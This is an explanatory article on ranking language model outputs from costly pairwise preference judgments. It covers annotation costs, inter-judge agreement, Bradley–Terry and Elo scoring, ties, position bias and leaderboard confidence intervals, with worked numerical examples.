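# Ranking language model outputs from pairwise preferences when each comparison is costly

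## Preference queries and where their cost is the limit

People who build, buy or study large language models often need to know which outputs are better, or which model produces better ones. Essays, legal memos and travel advice have no answer key, so one common method is to show someone two outputs for the same request and ask which is better. This question is called a *preference query*, or a comparison, and the one who answers it is the *judge*. The judge can be a member of the public, a paid annotator, an expert in the field or another language model, usually called an *LLM judge*. Statistical methods then turn the judges' answers into a ranking.

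*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which two models get the same prompt and a judge picks one of the two responses, sometimes with a tie as a third option. Each answer carries little information. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) records each query as a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred response, which omits how much better the preferred response was and the judge's reasons.

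Judges also make mistakes, or at least contradict one another. *Noisy sorting* means recovering the order of a list from comparisons that are sometimes wrong. *Fullrank* (Niederman, 2025), which describes a small tool for this, gives some everyday examples: the best chess player wins only 60% of decisive games against the second best, and only three-quarters of human raters prefer one model's completion to another's. The *error rate*, p, is the chance that an answer goes against the true order of the pair. The *margin*, δ, is the distance between one half and the chance that a judge prefers one item to the other. If three-quarters of raters prefer the first completion, the margin is 0.25; a 56% win rate is a margin of 0.06. Where a true order exists and judges are right more often than not, δ = ½ − p. Where tastes simply differ and there is no true order, only the margin is defined.

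The *query budget* is the number of comparisons somebody can afford, in money, hours or computation, and it runs out quickly. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, wanted to rank seven versions of a model on 40 test prompts. Seven models make 21 pairs, so comparing every pair on every prompt would have taken 840 human judgments. They collected 263. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, the resulting 95% interval put the runner-up anywhere from 120 points behind the winner to 105 points ahead of it. An LLM judge, by contrast, compared every pair on 138 prompts, 2,898 comparisons in all, and the corresponding interval shrank to between 76 behind and 28 ahead. (It was a different judge, of course, so the narrower interval describes that judge's preferences and not the humans'.)

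### Why ask for comparisons and not grades

Judges can grade each output from 1 to 5 instead of comparing outputs in pairs. Each judge then makes n judgments for n outputs, whereas comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2, so pairwise comparison is worthwhile only if its benefits justify the extra judgments.

The main argument for preference queries is that graders do not share a scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a 2026 study of aesthetic judgment, the same experts both graded items and compared them in pairs. One expert's average grade was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. One expert gave an extreme grade, a 1 or a 5, to 10% of items, while another did so for 81%. A 4 from one expert does not mean the same thing as a 4 from another, so averaging their grades adds noise unrelated to the items.

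The experts' individual rankings were closer to the consensus when they compared than when they graded. The rank correlation between each expert and the consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for grades. The improvement is real but modest, since the two ranges mostly overlap. Experts still had personal habits when comparing. Some never declared a tie, while one declared ties 25.7% of the time, and those who declared many ties agreed less with the consensus.

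Frauen and colleagues express the common view that preferences are often simpler and more reliable to collect than absolute scores. *TaP* (2025), a framework for automatically generating preference data, uses pairwise comparison with LLM judges "despite its higher annotation cost" because its developers expected more precise labels. It also runs each comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses, to counter *position bias*, a judge's tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second.

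Comparisons also have an advantage over grades that matters more as models improve. Once most outputs get the top grade, the scale no longer separates them. A win rate avoids this ceiling because the baseline can be replaced with a stronger one. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) currently compare each model's output with a human expert's, but they point out that a stronger model could later replace the human as the baseline.

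A comparison does not, however, show whether either item is good. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) and similar projects rank research reports against each other, and the top report could still be useless to its reader. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which measures the economic value of AI work, states that comparison with an expert's deliverable establishes neither absolute quality nor real savings. Comparing can also be difficult, because one long response is rarely better than another in every respect, as CH-Wang and colleagues observe. The judge has to weigh, say, a clearer structure against a missing fact and then choose one response.

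### What is being ranked, and for what

"Ranking model outputs" covers several jobs that differ in how much they demand of a budget.

When the items are candidate answers to one prompt and someone wants the best of them, the texts are fixed, so all the noise comes from the judges. When the items are whole models, judges can only compare samples of their work, so the result of each query also depends on which prompt was used and which response each model happened to write. Patwardhan and colleagues dealt with this by sampling each model three times on each task and giving each sample to three different graders. When the items are documents that a search system has retrieved, an LLM judge has to put them in order while a user waits, so the number of model calls is the constraint more than their price.

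The goal matters just as much:

- A *full order* places every item. Much of the effort goes into separating neighbours, including neighbours at the bottom that nobody may care about.
- *Top-k ranking* finds the best k items and leaves the rest unordered.
- Finding the *single best* item is the case k = 1.
- A *score for training* is a different kind of product. The comparisons teach a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for responses that people would prefer. Its purpose is to score responses no judge has seen, so covering many prompts can matter more than ordering any one set of responses correctly.

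A fixed baseline also reduces the number of comparisons needed to add a model. GDPval compares every model with the same human-made deliverables, so adding an eighth model to the seven in the study requires one more set of comparisons instead of seven. The drawback is that models are compared with each other only indirectly, through their results against the human work.

### What one comparison costs

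Most of the cost of a human comparison is paying for the time annotators spend reading. CH-Wang and colleagues timed annotators who read a difficult question and two long answers and then chose between them. Reading and choosing took 419 seconds on average. When annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked and ticked reasons for each, the average rose to 455 seconds, an increase of only about 9%.

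The cost of those seven minutes depends on who does the comparison. At the low end, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour. At that wage, a 419-second comparison costs about $1.75 before any platform fee. More than half of the workers with a target time per task felt that it was often too short for accurate work, which suggests that some of the errors in cheap comparisons come from the way employers buy them.

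Published prices for crowd work are mostly for labels on single items, which are quicker to produce than comparisons, so they give a lower bound on what a comparison costs. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, crowd workers cost 8.3 cents per label. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives a price of £0.41 per example labelled by three workers, or about 14 pence a label. Usable labels can cost more than the listed price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers paid every worker but kept only some workers' answers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost more per 100 examples, at $68.75, but were cheaper per usable answer.

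The market has also been moving towards more qualified judges. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a page that gathers openings from many platforms, showed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $150. These figures cover all kinds of AI training work, including comparisons, and are advertised rates, not confirmed wages. Rates for the same kind of work vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists one platform with a median advertised rate of $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, and another with a median of $24. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports offers of up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers.

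Large developers hire many people for this work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who improve ChatGPT for OpenAI. Each contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several generated responses. The first two steps serve only to understand the request, and the contractor has to do them however many responses there are to rate.

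GDPval shows how expensive a comparison can be. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. A grader in the same occupation receives the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, often including a spreadsheet or slide deck, and ranks the deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison took over an hour on average. An expert's first grading of a given task took an average of 109 minutes, which they value at $86 using median wages for the occupation. They add that this probably understates the market cost of such experienced people. At the $300 an hour in the December job listings, 109 minutes would cost $545.

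The study's design called for three samples of each model's work on each of 220 tasks, with three graders per sample, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour per comparison, ranking one model takes one expert about a year of full-time work.

The gap between "over an hour" and 109 minutes probably arises because an expert who has already worked through the reference files grades the next deliverable faster. If so, the tenth query on a task takes much less time than the first. Most of the mathematics of ranking assumes that every query takes the same time, which is more realistic for short texts than for a legal file.

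On leaderboards such as LM Arena, unpaid members of the public choose between anonymous models, so the preference data is limited by how many people vote and what they ask.

LLM judges are much cheaper than paid people, though the margin varies. The sentiment study estimated that labelling one example, at about 10,000 tokens (word fragments), would cost at most $0.0025 on a self-hosted model and about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro, a frontier model at the time. The higher figure is close to what the study's crowd workers cost. The cost of a real comparison also depends on how the judge is set up. Judging each pair a second time with the positions swapped doubles it, and long instructions add to it because providers charge for every token the judge reads. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, the LLM judges read nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, plus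 up to eight worked example pairs, before each comparison.

The table lists these figures. None of them is a fixed price, and the models and API charges in the 2025 entries are already out of date.

| Judge and material | Source | Price or time | Agreement | Number collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, short comments (single labels) | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, April 2026 | $0.083 per label | not given | 5,000 labels |
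| Crowd workers, pronouns (single labels) | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, November 2026 | $0.93 per usable example; 36–72 seconds each | not given | not given |
| Annotators, pairs of long answers | CH-Wang and colleagues, December 2025 | 419 seconds per comparison | kappa 0.47 | 263 to rank seven models |
| Experts, research ideas | *Ideation Arena*, August 2026 | not given | 56.8%; alpha about 0.60 | over 6,000 |
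| Experts, research reports | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, February 2026 | not given | 71.4%; kappa 0.43 | 5,651 pairs, three judges each |
| Professionals, work deliverables | Patwardhan and colleagues, October 2025 | over an hour; 109 minutes and $86 on first review | 71% | 1,980 per model |
| Public voters | LM Arena | no wage | not given | as many as visitors cast |
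| LLM judge, about 10,000 tokens (single labels) | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, May 2026 | $0.0025 to $0.36 | not given | not given |
| LLM judge, work deliverables | Patwardhan and colleagues, October 2025 | "faster and cheaper" than experts | 66% with experts | 208 of 220 tasks |

Buyers also differ in how many judges they assign to each pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses two public datasets, one with two crowd workers and two experts for every pair and one with three to five annotators. Many other open datasets have a single annotator per item, which buys more pairs for the same money but makes it impossible to see how often judges would have disagreed.

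### From agreement to error rate

When there is no answer key, researchers cannot observe a judge's error rate directly, but under simple assumptions they can calculate it from how often two judges agree.

Suppose every pair has a true order, each judge is right with probability 1 − p, and judges err independently. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

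A = (1 − p)² + p² = ½ + 2δ².

Two judges who are each right 75% of the time therefore agree with each other only 62.5% of the time. By the same calculation, the 71% agreement between GDPval's experts corresponds to judges who are each right about 82% of the time. Agreement is lower than accuracy because either judge can make a mistake.

Researchers often report a chance-corrected measure such as *kappa*, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With two equally common answers, kappa is 2A − 1, or 4δ². The experts who compared research reports agreed 71.4% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.428, the same value as in their study. The annotators in CH-Wang and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.47, which would make them right about 84% of the time.

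By the same reasoning, the ceiling for a grader is well above the human agreement rate, because a grader that was always right would agree with an individual expert 82% of the time, not 71%. The research-report study treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model that learns from its labels, and takes its own model's 65.7% as evidence that little room remains. Patwardhan and colleagues likewise note that their automated grader's 66% agreement with experts is only five points below the experts' agreement with each other. But a grader needs to be right only about 75% of the time to agree with such experts 66% of the time, so on these assumptions the gap in accuracy is closer to seven or eight points.

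The assumptions are strong, and each of them fails in some cases. GDPval allows ties and gives half credit when one judge calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so the conversion is rough. If experts share a bias toward attractive formatting, they will agree even when they are wrong, and the formula will overstate their accuracy. Most importantly, agreement depends on the pairs as well as the judges. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports low agreement among experts across six systems, several of them similar in quality, and substantially higher agreement when the analysis kept only a strong, a middling and a weak one. Patwardhan and colleagues likewise found that agreement was highest for the least capable models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. An agreement rate from one study is thus a poor guide to the error rate in another, unless the systems being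 compared are about equally close in quality.

Nor does low agreement doom a ranking. For *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared research ideas from language models, and where two or more experts judged the same pair they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. Yet when the researchers repeatedly dropped half the annotators and recomputed the leaderboard, its order barely moved, with an average rank correlation of 0.98 to the full version. Thousands of votes had averaged out much of the individual disagreement. (A stable leaderboard can still be wrong, if the votes lean the same way for a bad reason.)

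Disagreement between judges may not always be error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) separates noise, which comes from slips, fatigue and unclear guidelines, from signal, which comes from people's differing beliefs and experience. If two people count the words in a document and disagree, at least one has made a mistake, but reasonable people will differ on whether a remark is sexist, however carefully they work, because they draw on their own backgrounds. Shorter tasks and clearer instructions reduce noise, but they should not reduce signal. A buyer who raises agreement by writing ever stricter rules may end up measuring how well judges follow the rules instead of what they prefer. The research-report experts agreed more about law and regulation (kappa 0.50) than about the arts (0.35), as one would expect if some of the disagreement is taste.

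### When the price of a query does not matter

Clever ways of saving comparisons are worth having only when comparisons are scarce, and often they are not.

Judges aren't needed when a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic or code that has tests. Patwardhan and colleagues used expert comparisons because their tasks were too complex to grade automatically with confidence. When a program can check only part of what matters, judges can compare outputs on the rest, such as the readability of code that passes its tests.

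Large differences also take few comparisons to detect. In the GDPval study, GPT-4o, already an old model, beat the human professional on only 12.5% of tasks. A few dozen comparisons would have been enough to show that it was well behind. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study, won or tied 47.6% of the time. The other nineteen hundred comparisons are useful for models like this, which are close to parity.

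A cheap judge is sometimes good enough. In the hate-speech study, GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments for $28, while people labelled 5,000 of them for $416. At such prices, a team may do better to label everything than to spend a week working out which items to skip. Whether the judge is good enough depends on the kind of errors it makes, because random errors average out over many queries but a consistent bias remains however many queries the team buys. GDPval's automated grader, which is built on an OpenAI model, agreed less well with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. Such a grader might work well for comparing two drafts from the same model, but it is a poor choice for deciding whether OpenAI's model beats a competitor's. Its makers do not consider it a full substitute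 for the experts.

Keeping the number of comparisons low therefore matters when there is no automatic check, the outputs are close in quality, and the judges are either expensive or too biased to trust alone.

### Sixteen answers to one question

To compare the methods, suppose a model has written 16 candidate answers to one question. The answers have a true order from best to worst, which nobody knows. A judge can compare any two answers and picks the better one three times in four, whichever two they are. Each judgment is independent, even when a pair is repeated. So p = 0.25 and δ = 0.25 on every pair, and there are 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 possible pairs.

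The error rate is plausible, since it is about the same as the rate for GDPval's automated grader in the rough conversion above. But it is unrealistic to use the same rate for every pair, because real judges would find it much easier to compare the best answer with the worst than the third with the fourth. An LLM judge would also tend to repeat its mistake if asked about the same pair twice, so each new judgment is best thought of as coming from a different person.

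Asking about every pair once would cost about 30 cents with the self-hosted model in the sentiment study's estimate and $43 with GPT-5.2 Pro. Asking again with the positions swapped would double both costs. Annotators who took 419 seconds a pair at $15 an hour would take 14 hours and cost $210. Experts at GDPval's first-review rate would take 218 hours and cost $10,320, though they would surely speed up after the first few pairs, since the question stays the same.

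Of the 120 answers paid for, about 30 would be wrong, and nothing would show which ones. The best candidate would win 11.25 of its 15 comparisons on average and the second best 10.75. This gap is only half a win, while chance gives each candidate's total a standard deviation of about 1.7 wins. Someone who simply counted wins would therefore often choose the wrong candidate.

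## Turning comparisons into scores and a ranking

Counting wins was at least fair to the sixteen answers, because each was compared with all fifteen others. Most real collections of comparisons are less even. On a public leaderboard, models join and leave at different times, so they face different opponents. The ratings in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, which launched the leaderboard now called Arena, imply that GPT-3.5-Turbo would win about 35% of its votes against GPT-4-Turbo and about 63% against the much smaller PPLX-7B-Online. Counting wins would make GPT-3.5-Turbo look weak or strong depending on which of the two it faced more often.

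One remedy is to calculate a model's win rate against each opponent separately, then average those rates with equal weight. Frauen and colleagues call the result a Borda score. It requires a win rate for every pair, but two models that were never compared have none. Most leaderboards instead fit a statistical model that gives each language model a single score, which lets them use results against shared opponents to estimate the missing win rates.

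### The Bradley–Terry model

The *Bradley–Terry model* makes the chance that item i beats item j depend only on the gap between their scores, sᵢ and sⱼ:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps are meaningful. If πᵢ = exp(sᵢ) is the item's *strength*, the formula becomes πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ), and the ratio of two strengths is the odds that one item beats the other. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

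Multiplying scores by 400 / ln 10, or about 173.7, converts them to Elo points. Leaderboards usually also add a constant such as 1,000. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call such rescaling purely cosmetic because it doesn't change the predicted win rates.

The model makes the strong assumption that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at two to one and B beats C at two to one, then A must beat C at four to one, or 80% of the time. This lets the model predict the results of comparisons that were never made, but the predictions go wrong when judges disagree systematically or preferences form cycles.

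### Fitting the scores

Let wᵢⱼ be the number of times i beat j. If votes are independent, the probability of the whole record, its *likelihood*, is the product of the probabilities of the individual votes:

L = ∏ (πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ))^wᵢⱼ, over all ordered pairs i, j.

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make L as large as possible. Setting the derivative of log L to zero gives one equation for each item:

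wins of i = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of times i and j met. The right-hand side is the number of wins the model predicts for i against the opponents it actually had. At the best fit, then, every item's predicted wins equal its real wins, a property that Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit to Stephen Fienberg.

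The equation uses only each item's total wins and its list of opponents, so once the matches have taken place, a win over the strongest opponent counts no more than a win over the weakest. If every pair met equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks items by their win counts. Fitting the model would not have corrected the choice of the person who picked the wrong one of sixteen answers, but it would have estimated how far apart the answers were and how uncertain those distances were.

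The equations have no general closed-form solution, so software solves them by repetition. Zermelo's method starts with any positive strengths and repeatedly replaces πᵢ with

(wins of i) / Σⱼ nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ),

where the sum covers the whole fraction nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranges the same equation into a different update,

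πᵢ ← [Σⱼ wᵢⱼ πⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)] / [Σⱼ wⱼᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)],

and proves that it reaches the same answer. In some of his tests it was over a hundred times faster. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) also finds that Newman's version may be the more efficient choice.

The model is also an ordinary logistic regression, which most statistical packages can fit. Each vote becomes a row with +1 in the column of one item, −1 in the column of the other and zeros elsewhere. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where people compare answers to scientific questions, fits its leaderboard this way.

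### Three items and thirty votes

Suppose A beats B by 7 votes to 3, B beats C by 7 to 3, and A beats C by 8 to 2. A has 15 wins out of 20, B has 10 and C has 5. By symmetry B lies midway between the others, so a single number d gives the gap between neighbours. A's predicted wins must come to 15:

10 / (1 + exp(−d)) + 10 / (1 + exp(−2d)) = 15.

The solution is d ≈ 0.76, or about 131 Elo points. On its own, a 7–3 result would give a gap of 147 points, while the 8–2 result would give 241 points for the two steps together, or 120 each. The fitted gap lies between these per-step values and predicts 6.8 wins in ten for the stronger of two neighbours and 8.2 for A against C.

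With all strengths starting at 1, one pass of Zermelo's method gives odds of 2.6 to one that A beats C, and one pass of Newman's gives 4.0 to one. The final odds are 4.5 to one.

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. He assumed that each item makes an impression on the judge that varies between occasions, and that the judge picks the item with the stronger impression. If the impressions are normally distributed with the same variance for every item, the chance that i beats j is Φ(μᵢ − μⱼ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and μ is measured in standard deviations of the difference between two impressions. Fitted to the same thirty votes, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats B 67.7% of the time and C 82.1% of the time, while Bradley–Terry predicts 68.1% and 81.9%, and thirty votes are too few to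 distinguish the two models. The curves differ noticeably only for very lopsided pairs, and leaderboards mostly use the logistic one because it is easier to compute.

### What one answer is worth

The precision of an estimated score gap depends on how evenly the two items are matched. Here p is the probability that the first item wins, not a judge's error rate. If y is 1 when the first item wins and 0 when it loses, the derivative of one vote's log-likelihood with respect to the score gap is y − p. The variance of this derivative, p(1 − p), is the vote's *Fisher information*. Information adds up over independent votes, and the variance of the estimated gap is roughly one divided by the total.

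In terms of the margin δ, the information is ¼ − δ², which is largest when the match is even:

| Chance of winning | Information per vote | Votes needed to match one even vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.188 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out the leaderboard's statistics, explains the same fact in an appendix using the log-odds, which change with the win rate p at a rate of 1 / (p(1 − p)). A small error in an extreme win rate therefore becomes a large error in the score. Winning 99 votes out of 100 instead of 98 raises a model's estimated lead by 122 Elo points, while winning 51 instead of 50 raises it by only 7.

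This is information about the *size* of a gap. Lopsided matches need the fewest votes to show which of two items is better, so someone who wants only the order can stop after a few. But leaderboards publish scores, and close matches are more useful for estimating those.

In the three-item example, the ten votes between A and B provide 10 × 0.68 × 0.32 = 2.17 units of information about their gap. The twenty votes involving C add 0.88 units, because A's lead over C and B's lead over C together imply A's lead over B. These amounts combine as electrical conductances do, in series along the route through C and in parallel with the direct votes. The total of 3.05 units gives a standard error of 0.57, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.37 to 1.88, or −63 to 326 Elo points.

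So A might win from 41% to 87% of its matches against B, and the votes don't show that A is better. The same is true of B against C. Only the gap between A and C is clearly above zero, at 263 points with an interval from 50 to 475. All these intervals use a normal approximation, which is rough with ten votes per pair.

### Elo updates and why Chatbot Arena dropped them

Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess, where players improve and decline over the years. The system adjusts ratings after each game instead of refitting the whole record:

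new R_A = R_A + K(S − E).

S is the result for player A (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), and E is the result the ratings predict, 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula in Elo points. K sets the size of the rating change. With K = 32, a player who beats an equally rated opponent gains 16 points, and the opponent loses 16.

Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose two models start with equal ratings and one wins seven votes out of ten. With K = 32, that model ends 127 points ahead if its three losses came first, but only 43 points ahead if they came last. A Bradley–Terry fit gives 147 points in both cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the online Elo update as a form of logistic regression that never converges. This lets the ratings follow changes in the models' true strengths, but it is a drawback when those strengths are fixed.

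Chatbot Arena used Elo updates from its launch in 2023, but the ratings were unstable. A large K gave the latest votes too much weight, while a small K kept new models from moving up quickly. The team first shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders and combined the resulting scores. This steadied the scores, but confidence intervals from the same shuffles were too wide because they included the variation due to order.

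In December 2023 LMSYS announced a switch from Elo to Bradley–Terry fitting. It argued that, unlike with chess players, the complete record of games is available, so ratings don't need to be updated one game at a time, and most models do not change after release. The new ranking was almost the same as the old one, but the intervals improved because they now reflected how many votes each model had. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) likewise computes Elo ratings and then adds a Bradley–Terry fit to remove the effect of order.

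However, the assumption of fixed strength fails if a company changes the model behind a name. LMSYS therefore rated the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 separately, at 1201 and 1152 respectively. Users may have preferred the older version, but the mix of users and prompts could also have shifted between the two periods. The older version had also never been compared with models added after its removal, so LMSYS put the older version back online to collect new votes.

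The name "Elo" outlived the method. Many leaderboards that publish Elo ratings, SciArena among them, compute them with a Bradley–Terry fit.

### What the data must satisfy

The likelihood does not always have a maximum at finite scores. If an item has won all its comparisons, raising its score always improves the fit, so its best-fitting score is infinite. This happens often when there are few comparisons. If the best of the sixteen answers had only three comparisons, it would win all of them 42% of the time.

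For the scores to be finite and uniquely determined, every item needs at least one win and one loss, but that is not enough. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other, and so have C and D, but A and B won every match against C and D. Every item has a win and a loss, yet the estimated gap between the two pairs is infinite. If neither A nor B had been compared with C or D, the data would not determine the gap.

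Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the scores are finite and unique exactly when, for every split of the items into two groups, each group has won at least one match against the other. Equivalently, if one draws an arrow from each winner to each item it beat, it must be possible to follow the arrows from any item to any other. Graph theorists call such a network *strongly connected*. Butler and Whelan point out that when the condition fails, fitting software usually gives no explicit warning and just runs until it reaches its iteration limit.

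Old votes help keep the comparison network connected. Arena still counts votes involving models it no longer displays because they provide information about the strength of the remaining models, according to an August 2025 entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

When the network of votes doesn't determine finite scores, a *prior*, an assumption about plausible scores made before any votes come in, keeps the estimates finite. Newman suggests treating every chance of beating the average item, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. This is mathematically the same as giving each item one extra win and one extra loss against an imaginary average opponent. An item that won all ten of its matches against average opponents would then have odds of 11 to 1 of beating another, a lead of 417 Elo points instead of an infinite lead. With few votes, the prior can matter as much as the data. Niederman's Fullrank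 also takes a Bayesian approach.

### Ties and the order of presentation

The basic model does not allow ties, so the usual fix is to count each one as half a win for both sides. *SciArena* gets the same effect by entering every vote twice and counting a tie as one win for each model. This doubles the apparent amount of data, so standard errors calculated as if the copies were independent will be too small by a factor of √2.

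Counting a tie as half a win for each side works well for estimating strengths, according to Butler and Whelan, though it violates the model's assumption about how results arise. It also narrows the gap between scores. For example, six wins, two losses and two ties become a 7–3 record, which gives a gap of 147 Elo points, compared with 191 if the ties are dropped and the record is 6–2.

Roger Davidson's 1970 extension makes a tie a third possible outcome:

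P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ)),

with P(i wins) = πᵢ divided by the same denominator. The parameter ν sets how common ties are overall. For any given ν, ties are most likely between equally strong items, so a tie is still evidence that two items are close.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) questions whether that is true of language models. Draws made up 30–40% of the matches in three sets of leaderboard data, and ignoring them when updating the ratings improved predictions of later results by 1–3%. One explanation is that a draw often reflects the prompt more than the models. In an example from Chiang, Zheng and colleagues' paper, someone asks which of two films came out first. GPT-4 and the weaker Llama 2 both answer correctly, in almost the same words, and the LLM judge calls a tie. The verdict is reasonable, but it shows only that both models can handle an easy question.

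A similar extension accounts for position bias. It multiplies the strength of whichever item comes first by a constant γ, like a home advantage in sport, and estimates γ along with the strengths. Arena added a term of this kind in May 2026 after finding that votes from a new type of session favoured the model on the left.

### Errors that allow for a wrong model

The standard error of 0.57 in the three-item example is calculated using p(1 − p) as the variance of each vote, with p taken from the fitted model. If the model is wrong, the standard error may be wrong too. *Robust* standard errors avoid this by measuring from the data how much the votes vary around the fitted probabilities.

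The ordinary calculation estimates the variance of the scores as H⁻¹, the inverse of the matrix H that describes the curvature of the log-likelihood. The robust version uses H⁻¹GH⁻¹, where G is the sum, over all votes, of the outer product of each vote's log-likelihood gradient with itself. Statisticians call this the *sandwich* estimator because G sits between two copies of H⁻¹. When the model is right, G and H agree in large samples, and the formula reduces to H⁻¹. In the three-item example, both methods give 0.57 because the votes fit the model closely.

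Chiang and colleagues chose sandwich intervals over the *bootstrap*, which refits the model to many random resamples of the votes, after comparing the two on 213,576 past votes. The sandwich intervals were wider but more stable in small samples, and slightly narrower in large ones. According to Arena, however, the live leaderboard used the bootstrap until July 2025, when it switched to intervals from a closed-form equation. The new intervals closely matched the old ones and took a fraction of the computation.

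When preferences do not fit the scoring model, robust standard errors give intervals for the best-fitting scores, but those scores may still order some pairs wrongly. The standard sandwich formula also treats votes as independent. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people, so some people voted more than once. Several votes from one person who consistently prefers long answers carry less information than the same number from different people.

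### Correcting for unequal sampling

If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly true, the choice of which pairs to compare most often would affect only the precision of the scores. When the model is only approximately true, that choice also changes the scores themselves. Suppose judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, but split evenly between A and C. No set of scores fits all three results. With equal numbers of votes per pair, the fit puts A 23 Elo points above B. If the preference rates stay the same but A and C are compared ten times as often as the other pairs, A's lead over B shrinks to 3 points.

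Chiang and colleagues therefore weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of choosing that pair. A vote on a pair chosen a tenth as often as another counts ten times as much, and the fit estimates the scores that equal sampling would give. In the example, A's lead returns to 23 points.

Reweighting can give a few votes from rare pairs a large influence, which makes the scores less certain. When Arena introduced an improved version of the scheme in July 2025, it reported wider intervals and expected more ties as a result.

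The current sampling policy gives public models roughly equal chances of appearing, with higher chances for new and leading ones. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that reweighting makes the scores "remain unbiased" whatever the sampling probabilities. This is true only if every pair of models has some chance of being compared. Reweighting can't replace the missing votes between a retired model and one released after it left, so scores for such pairs rely on the statistical model's assumption that odds can be chained through other models.

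### From scores to tied ranks

Sorting a list by score gives every item its own place, even when the votes are not enough to distinguish it from its neighbours. Chiang and colleagues instead calculate each model's rank by adding 1 to the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can share a place.

LMArena (2025) announced a different display in November of that year. Arena's *ranking method* shows a *raw rank*, which is just the position by score, next to a *rank spread* from the best to the worst plausible rank. The best rank is the one Chiang and colleagues calculated. The worst is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of the model's own. Applied to the three items, with their average score set at zero, the rules give:

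| Item | Wins out of 20 | Elo points | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 131 | 12 to 251 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 10 | 0 | −109 to 109 | 2 | 1–3 |
| C | 5 | −131 | −251 to −12 | 3 | 2–3 |

Under the 2024 rule, A and B would share first place and C would be second. Arena's post adds that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. Taken literally, this also makes A and C tied, because both could be second. But A's whole interval lies above C's, and the intervals are the better guide to whether two models are tied.

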